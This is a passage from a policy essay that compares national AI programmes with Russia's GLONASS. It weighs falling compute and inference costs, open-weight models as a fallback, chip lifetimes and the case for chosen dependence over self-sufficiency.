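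Even the low end of the range makes a great difference. If the compute needed merely halves each year while chips go on improving at their present rate, a model that cost C to train will cost

C ÷ (2 × 1.49)ᵀ

after T years. For a $100 million model and a five-year pause, that is about $430,000. At the same rates of progress, then, the pause multiplies the cost of matching the frontier by more than 500 and divides the cost of reaching the old level by more than 200.

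The price of using a model of a given ability also falls over time. Roodman and Bye find that it has fallen 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of five- to tenfold a year. The 13-fold rate should not be extended over five years for any one level of ability, because the decline slows. Roodman and Bye report that the price falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the price would fall more than 2,000-fold in five years.

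There may be a limit to how far the cost of running a capable model can fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models below a certain size may never be good at long, varied tasks, and that heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle. They also do better on tests than in ordinary use, so the measured fall in price probably overstates the real one somewhat.

The third premise is therefore true of AI at a fixed level of capability and mostly false at the frontier. Russia did not have to choose between the two, because once GLONASS could give a good position anywhere on Earth, it did nearly everything that GPS did. An AI programme restored to its level of five years earlier would be useful in hospitals and tax offices but would still be behind the frontier.

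### A free alternative

During the lapse, Russian civilians could use GPS. Open-weight models give AI users a similar fallback today. If a national model falls behind or its developer closes, a hospital or a bank can download an open-weight one instead. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap of eight index points equals nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. The lag is also longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that open models were six to seven months behind.

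Many companies already choose these models for their price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less than frontier models.

A free alternative makes a lapse less painful but probably also more likely. Russian surveyors and sailors had little reason to complain about GLONASS while GPS worked. Similarly, few voters would miss a national model if they could get a better one from China for free, and a finance minister looking for savings would know that. A national programme would be safer if it offered something the free models did not, such as good service in a small language or computers inside the country.

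Users of open-weight models still depend on companies to publish new ones, and companies change their minds about doing so. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases and that Meta planned to keep its next model closed at first, after its chief executive had argued for openness in 2024. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. If all of them stopped publishing today, the best open model would be about 16 months behind the frontier in a year. That lag would hardly matter for routine work, but it would be a serious handicap in cyberdefence.

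### Self-sufficiency or chosen dependence

The last premise, that a restored system brings independence, is only partly true even of GLONASS. Russia can launch and operate its satellites by itself but has relied on foreign electronics to build them. Most national AI programmes depend on foreign chips far more heavily, and people who study these programmes disagree about whether to fight that dependence or manage it.

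Song and colleagues argue for managing dependence on foreign AI. They think full self-sufficiency is out of reach for nearly every country, and that a state which shuts itself off from the best models loses power to those that use them. In their view, a government has to balance control over its systems, access to the best technology and consistency among its policies, because it cannot maximise all three. They advise most governments to secure reliable access to foreign models, use AI widely, and gain bargaining power by becoming hard to replace in some part of the supply chain. They would still keep some computing capacity at home for health care, national security and other critical services, though they think people often exaggerate how much is needed.

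Benaich, who invests in AI companies, is just as sceptical of national models, but he concludes that countries become more dependent the harder they push for independence in AI. The United Arab Emirates is spending $20 billion on a "sovereign" data centre project with OpenAI that runs on American chips and software. France celebrated Mistral as a breakthrough for European sovereignty, but more efficient Chinese models soon overtook it. Benaich would rather countries spent the money on chips that are merely good enough, engineering tools and expert data.

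That conclusion fits the Emirates better than China, whose push for independence has produced leading models and domestic chips, though the chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Benaich also treats infrastructure as the part of AI that lasts. Chips do outlast a model's lead, but a country that owns a data centre still has to replace most of its chips within about six years.

The short life of AI chips is one of the best arguments for self-sufficiency. Russia has kept GLONASS going through 12 years of sanctions on satellite electronics, but a ban on AI chips would do damage sooner. If a country buys the same number of chips every year and each lasts five years, a ban leaves it with half its stock after two and a half years and nothing after five. More efficient models would partly offset the loss by letting the remaining chips serve more people, but only if the models' level of ability stayed the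 same.

A supplier country can also cut off access without warning, as the United States did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. A country that waits for such an order before building its own models will be too late. And a second system can change how the leading country behaves. The United States agreed to make GPS and Galileo compatible only after Europe had committed to building Galileo.

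These are good reasons to want self-sufficiency, but they do not make it attainable. Even the United States and China import essential parts. For everyone else, the disagreement is over whether a country whose suppliers withdrew would need to match the frontier or only need a fixed level of ability to keep its hospitals and ministries running. It would fail to match the frontier even after years of trying, but it could have the fixed level fairly cheaply with a downloaded model and a stock of chips.

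Sber's example set-up for GigaChat 4, a large and capable Russian model, uses 16 Nvidia H100s. Isambard-AI has enough processors for more than 300 such set-ups, each of which could serve many people at once. Britain could therefore keep a useful emergency service running on a machine it already owns, provided it replaced the chips in time.

Chosen dependence is the better policy for most countries on these grounds, but it limits their options. According to Song and colleagues, the Emirates got access to advanced American compute by accepting US export controls and limits on working with China. A country that signs such an agreement gives up one of its alternatives, and with it some of the freedom of choice that Song and colleagues regard as the substance of sovereignty. The arrangement is also least reassuring for armed forces and cyberdefence, where a fixed level of ability is not enough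 because an opponent may have the newest model.
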